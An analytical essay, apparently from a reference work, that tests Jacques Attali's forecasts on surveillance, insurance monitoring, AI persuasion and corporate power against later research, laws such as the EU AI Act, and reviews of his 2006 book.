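Someone who swipes through 200 short videos in an evening makes more choices than her grandmother made in a week of shopping, but she hardly weighs any of them, and an algorithm selects each video based on her earlier swipes. She is used to choosing, but also to choosing from whatever a company shows her. If habits of consumption carry over into politics, as Attali believes, she will bring this habit to politics too.

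His optimism is also about the weakness of rulers who govern by fear. A government that distracts people has less need to frighten them, so rule by distraction could last even if rule by fear fails. Attali counts being "connected" among the qualities that make a society hard to rule, although platforms reach people through those same connections. He writes that no system except democracy can sustainably govern "free individuals", but the attention column is about whether people will remain free in this sense.

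The three waves of the 2006 book could reconcile these forecasts, since things get worse in the book before hyperdemocracy arrives around 2060. On this reading, the loss of attention and the hybrid regimes belong to the bad decades, and the demanding citizen returns afterwards. The dates fit fairly well, but the causes differ. In the 2006 book, the market escapes democratic control and altruistic movements have to tame it, whereas in the 2026 columns the market itself produces the people who restore democracy. The hyperempire also has no state above it, while the hybrid regimes seem to be strong states.

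A sequence also cannot explain a recovery if the bad period destroys what the recovery needs. People who live through a financial crash can still think clearly about its causes, but a population that had lost the ability to pay deliberate attention would struggle to notice the loss.

Attali could answer that attention is a habit people can relearn. He must believe something like this, since he asks schools to teach critical thinking. He also expects some individuals and nations to escape, and they might lead the others out. But democracy would then depend on good schools and an attentive minority instead of the ordinary shopper. A government that relies on distraction has little reason to pay for those schools.

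The simplest way to reconcile the two columns is to read the loss of attention as a worst case and the return of democracy as a forecast. Both columns can be right if the worst case never happens, but Attali should then state that condition in his forecast, which he doesn't do.

### Jobs, mergers and an AI that "seems out of control"

Later in 2026, Attali wrote about AI mainly as one danger among many. In August he listed seven threats, including public debt, climate change, war and racism. AI appears in two of them, and he mentions neither surveillance nor attention.

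One threat is the concentration of companies in AI, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Attali reports that the value of mergers rose 41 percent in the first five months of the year while their number rose only 2 percent, so the average deal grew by about 38 percent. He concludes that a few dozen corporations are gaining market power "and thus political power" that American and European competition authorities will not soon be able to contain. Larger deals do suggest larger companies, but he does not explain here how market power becomes political power. He tried to in the Thiel column, where he described owners turning wealth into a claim to govern. His remedy is a global competition policy.

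The other threat is unemployment. Attali cites an OECD estimate that automation puts four million French jobs at high risk, and he calls this a quarter of the workforce. France has close to 30 million people in work, so four million is nearer one in seven. He also says the International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect "or even" eliminate 40 percent of jobs worldwide. The IMF's 2024 figure counts every job exposed to AI, including those it could make more productive. Attali wants large training programmes for occupations that AI will not eliminate.

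Attali had sounded less alarmed a few months earlier, when he opened a column by observing that great changes always bring "prophets of collapse" who announce, among other things, the end of work. *The robotization of life* begins with swarms of drones in Ukraine, piloted by onboard AI, that he says put several Russian infantry units out of action in the spring of 2026 without a Ukrainian soldier risking his life. Such weapons matter for his theory because a ruler who can fight without soldiers depends less on the consent of those who would otherwise serve.

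In the autumn Attali wrote that AI "seems out of control", in a list of apparent reasons for despair, after the climate and the disappearance of species and just before war at Europe's borders. He was much less worried in 2017, when he thought people had overestimated the risks as long as someone could unplug the machine. Still, "seems" is a cautious word, and most of what he wrote in 2026 is about companies ignoring governments, which is a different problem from operators losing control of a machine.

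## How the predictions compare with events and research

Researchers have studied car insurance that monitors drivers, facial recognition in China and persuasion by chatbots. Almost none of them set out to test Attali's predictions, but their results bear on four of his claims, which need to be judged separately: that voluntary monitoring becomes compulsory, that AI surveillance strengthens rulers, that personalized messages manipulate opinion, and that companies displace states.

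### From discount to obligation

According to the theory of unravelling, an insurer's discounts can make monitoring hard to refuse. The theory goes back to separate 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The American law professor Scott Peppet applied it to personal data in *Unraveling Privacy* (2011).

Suppose ten drivers cost their insurer between 100 and 1,000 euros a year, in steps of 100. Without driving data, the insurer charges everyone the average, 550. The five drivers who cost 500 or less save money by sharing their data, so the insurer then charges the other five their average, 800. At that price, the drivers who cost 600 and 700 share as well. The price rises to 900 and then to 950, and at each step one more driver gives in. The last driver pays 1,000 whether he shares or not.

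Now suppose each driver would give up 160 euros to keep the device out of the car. At a price of 550 euros, only the drivers who cost 100, 200 and 300 save enough to share their data. The price for the rest rises to 700, so the drivers who cost 400 and 500 share too. It then rises to 800, and the driver who costs 600 shares. The remaining four cost 850 on average. Sharing would save the cheapest of them 150 euros, less than his privacy is worth to him, so those four stay unmonitored.

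Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, found something similar at a large American insurer, using records of more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016. New customers could plug in a device that tracked their driving for up to six months, in return for possible discounts. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer disliked monitoring as much as losing $93, when six months of liability cover cost $380. This dislike kept participation low and stopped the unravelling. Competition also helped, because it kept the insurer from imposing a surcharge on unmonitored drivers to push them into the programme.

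The same study supports Attali on another point, since drivers who accepted the device became 30 percent safer while it was in the car. Peppet quotes a driver with a similar device who liked its "Big Brother" side: "Since I know I'm being watched, I'm on my best behavior." That attitude is very close to the willing conformity Attali described to Salomon in 1981.

Monitoring has spread in the United States since then. According to JD Power's *Digital Becomes the New Front Door for Auto Insurance Shopping* (2026), 20 percent of car insurance customers have policies priced by how they drive, as do 30 percent of recent shoppers. Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy* reports that nine of the ten largest insurers offer such programmes. Most are optional, but a few companies, such as Root, require every customer to join. For now, a driver who dislikes being monitored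 can go to a competitor.

In Italy, by contrast, the share of car policies with black boxes, which record mileage and driving style, has fallen, though unravelling should have pushed it up. *Report IPER IV trim 2022*, from the Italian insurance regulator IVASS, put the share at 22.1 percent in late 2022. It was 17.8 percent two years later (IVASS, 2025) and 17.7 percent at the end of 2025 (Musto, 2026, *Rca, rallenta l'aumento*). The boxes remain common in parts of the south, with 59.5 percent of policies in Caserta and 48.1 percent in Naples, where the average premium is 252 euros higher than in Aosta in the north. A discount is probably worth more to drivers there, which fits Attali's reasoning, but the share has fallen in both Caserta and Naples since 2022.

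How health insurers can use personal data depends on the law. In the American markets for individuals and small employers, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets insurers vary premiums by age, location, family size and tobacco use, but not by state of health, so they can't use blood pressure readings to set prices. But insurers may charge smokers up to 50 percent more, and employers may tie rewards worth up to 30 percent of the cost of coverage to health goals. Attali's hypothetical clients face both kinds of pressure. Life insurers have more freedom, and Jin and Vasserman mention that one of them, John Hancock, tracks and rewards exercise.

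Peppet sorts such laws into "don't ask", "don't tell" and "don't use" rules, and the Affordable Care Act belongs to the last kind. He argues that the usual remedy, giving people control over their own data, does not prevent unravelling, because an insurer can pressure anyone who is able to disclose. In a recent American case, the consumer protection agency, the FTC, accused General Motors and its subsidiary OnStar of selling location and driving data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. Its final order of January 2026 bans GM from passing such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and requires consent for most collection and sharing for twenty years. But the FTC points out that drivers may still send their data directly to insurers for a discount, and such voluntary disclosure worries Attali and Peppet more than secret collection does.

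### Facial recognition and protest

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance strengthens rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition technology. They found that police bought more of the technology in the quarter after unrest.

Measuring the effect of these purchases is harder, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, the economists used the weather, which influences whether people gather and which the police do not control. They predicted unrest from local weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and found that the same conditions produced less of it where police had already bought more AI.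 A stock of police AI one standard deviation above the average cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and a similar increase in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by half. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing rather than local wealth or competence.

The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, and in the simplest version of the calculation it is barely statistically significant. Beraja and colleagues also say that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI. Still, the finding supports Attali, though it fits poorly with his January 2026 column, in which he wrote that rulers who govern by fear eventually lose. He could reply that protests also give governments information. The economists cite an argument that news of local unrest helps Beijing monitor local officials, so a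 government that prevents protests may become less informed, as he predicts.

In a companion paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than mature democracies to buy Chinese facial recognition. But an established democracy can also use AI to monitor speech. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to search foreign students' social media accounts and cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. In June the department told student visa applicants to make their accounts public, and warned consular officers in a cable that restricted access could look like an attempt to hide something. Attali had predicted in 2006 that people who conceal their habits would be suspect from the start.

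Three American labour unions sued over the monitoring in October 2025 and said that members had deleted posts or stopped writing them. If so, this is self-surveillance without a device, under a norm set by a government. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign academics for pro-Palestinian speech, although his ruling was about arrests and deportations, not the software. The monitoring shows that AI can frighten people in a democracy, but it involves people who cannot vote there and provides little evidence about whether the technology helps a government stay in power.

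### What a personal profile adds to persuasion

Attali's account of manipulation in 2026 relies on messages that fit each reader's psychological profile. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 76,977 British adults. Each participant talked with one of 19 AI models, which tried to change their mind on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

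The leading models of spring 2025 moved participants' opinions by roughly 9 to 12 points in conversations that lasted an average of nine minutes, and more than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on further personal details such as age, ideology and party, but together these methods added less than half a point.

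| What changed | Added effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the most persuasive of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

The models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. This is a problem for Attali's remedy, which is for schools to train deliberate attention so that people don't react by reflex. The participants were already reading arguments and answering them, but paying attention does not protect people from a false statistic they have no time to check.

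Attali also expects power to go to whoever owns the biggest platforms. But when Hackenburg and colleagues let a small open model choose among several replies, its persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from the previous summer. A small party or a foreign intelligence service could run such a model on a laptop.

The experiment did not test all of his argument. Its participants were paid, so nobody had to capture their attention first, whereas the verdict against Meta and YouTube was about capturing attention. A platform also has far more information about its users than their age and party, and can use it to decide whom to approach, when and on which subject. The experiment still counts against the claim that tailoring the argument itself makes a large difference.

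Later research makes the general danger of persuasive AI look greater. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive, at least in writing, than ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. Attali was right to worry about persuasive machines, but he put too much weight on the psychological profile.

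### Companies and the states that regulate them

Attali's boldest claim is that companies will take over the functions of the state. Companies have already made some decisions that look like a government's. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Voters had no say in his decision, even though it influenced a military operation.

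Yet insurance, the industry at the centre of Attali's theory, depends heavily on the state. Liability insurance was compulsory in every American state that Jin and Vasserman studied. Without that law, many drivers could avoid monitoring by going uninsured. The states also require insurers to publish their pricing rules, and 15 states explicitly forbid them to set prices by anything except risk.

The European Union's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025, by companies as well as public bodies, when the score leads to unjustified treatment or harms people in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It also bans the mass scraping of photographs to build facial recognition databases and, except for medical or safety reasons, AI that infers emotions at work or in schools. Police may not use live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding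 a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These bans would not stop the insurer in Attali's book. Driving data are relevant to the risk of an accident, so a premium based on them would probably not count as social scoring. The Act classes AI that prices life and health insurance as high-risk, which requires documentation and human oversight but does not ban it, and those duties have yet to take effect. But if regulators enforce the law, a parliament has not lost control of the market, because it can ban a product and fine its maker a share of worldwide turnover.

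China is even harder to fit into a forecast of company rule. Beraja and colleagues write that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, was held for months after he angered the Communist Party. They also found that companies grew by selling surveillance to the state. Firms produced about 49 percent more software within two years of their first police contract in an area with recent unrest, and became about three times as likely to start exporting.

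Attali dates the hyperempire to around 2050, so none of this refutes him yet. But the evidence so far suggests that states and companies need each other, not that states are retreating. This gives people less reason to hope that one will protect them from the other. It also fits his definition of hypersurveillance, which always included public bodies, better than it fits his forecast.

### What reviewers made of the forecasts

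People who credit Attali as a forecaster usually start with the financial crisis. Akihiko Iketani (2017), a researcher at the electronics company NEC, does so in *21世紀の歴史*, a Japanese review with the same title as the translation of Attali's 2006 book. He credits Attali with foreseeing that American households would have to sell their homes, and that house prices and then the credit system built on them would collapse. However, he quotes the passage on house prices from a translation published in 2008, after the mortgage crisis had begun, so the quotation alone does not prove that Attali wrote those words in 2006. Iketani also finds it plausible that insurers will drive the use of wearable devices.

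Richardson (2007) reviewed the original edition of *Une brève histoire de l'avenir (A Brief History of the Future)* for the journal Foresight and called it a "persuasive megascenario". He also complained that the figures had no sources and that the United States seemed to be both the lasting leader in insurance and an empire in decline. Some of the figures Richardson lists can now be checked. Attali expected China's economy to overtake Japan's by 2015, and it did so in 2010. He predicted that China's annual income per person would be $6,000 in 2025, less than half the actual figure. He also expected life expectancy in developed countries to pass 90 by 2025, and no country is close. Attali often predicted the direction of change correctly but misjudged its size, which is a reason not to rely heavily on his dates.

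Bates's deeper objection is that Attali writes as though "history" itself drove events. He quotes a sentence in which history "will thus drive" human minds to merge into a universal intelligence. People drive events, so a forecast has to say which people, what they want and why they succeed. Bates thinks the book often fails to do this, for example when it predicts that the West will come to resemble Africa. He finds the passage about insurers realistic and does not mind what it predicts, because people who dislike surveillance could pay more or carry their own risks. Unravelling weakens that answer because it raises the price of refusing surveillance.

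Attali's defenders can point out that he says he wants to prevent the future he describes, as Iketani notes at the end of his review. Someone who believed that history had a fixed direction would have no reason to want this. But this defence reduces his laws of history to tendencies. A stronger defence is that people's motives are enough to explain his best predictions, without treating history as an actor. Insurers want fewer claims and careful drivers want discounts, so monitoring spreads unless a law or a dislike of being monitored prevents it. This defence works for his predictions about insurers, but it is much weaker for hyperconflict and hyperdemocracy, because he seldom shows who would have both the motive and the power to bring them about.

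### Deleuze, Zuboff and the willing customer

Two better-known theories partly overlap with Attali's. In *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990), the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze argued that power was leaving closed institutions such as prisons, schools and factories, and that control would become continuous and follow people everywhere. He cited Félix Guattari's image of a city where an electronic card opens each barrier but might be refused on a given day, while a computer tracks everyone's position. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff described companies that collect more data about behaviour than their services need, turn the data into predictions and sell these to other businesses. This gives them a reason to steer people towards the predicted behaviour.

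Attali's early theory differs from Zuboff's and Deleuze's because it explains why people would buy the instrument of control themselves, and it explains better than either why they might be grateful for surveillance. Zuboff's users mostly do not know what companies take from them, as with the drivers in the General Motors case. Attali's clients know and accept it because they want to be healthy, safe and normal, and to pay less. The watcher in his theory is an insurer, which, unusually, has a reason to improve the client's conduct as well as predict it. However, Attali documents his claims in far less detail than Zuboff documents the practices of Google and Facebook, and he took the risk of giving dates, which Deleuze avoided.

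His 2026 columns are somewhat less original in this respect. They discuss companies that capture attention, which do not need their users to be healthy or careful. This makes the columns much closer to Zuboff's theory than to his own 2006 book.
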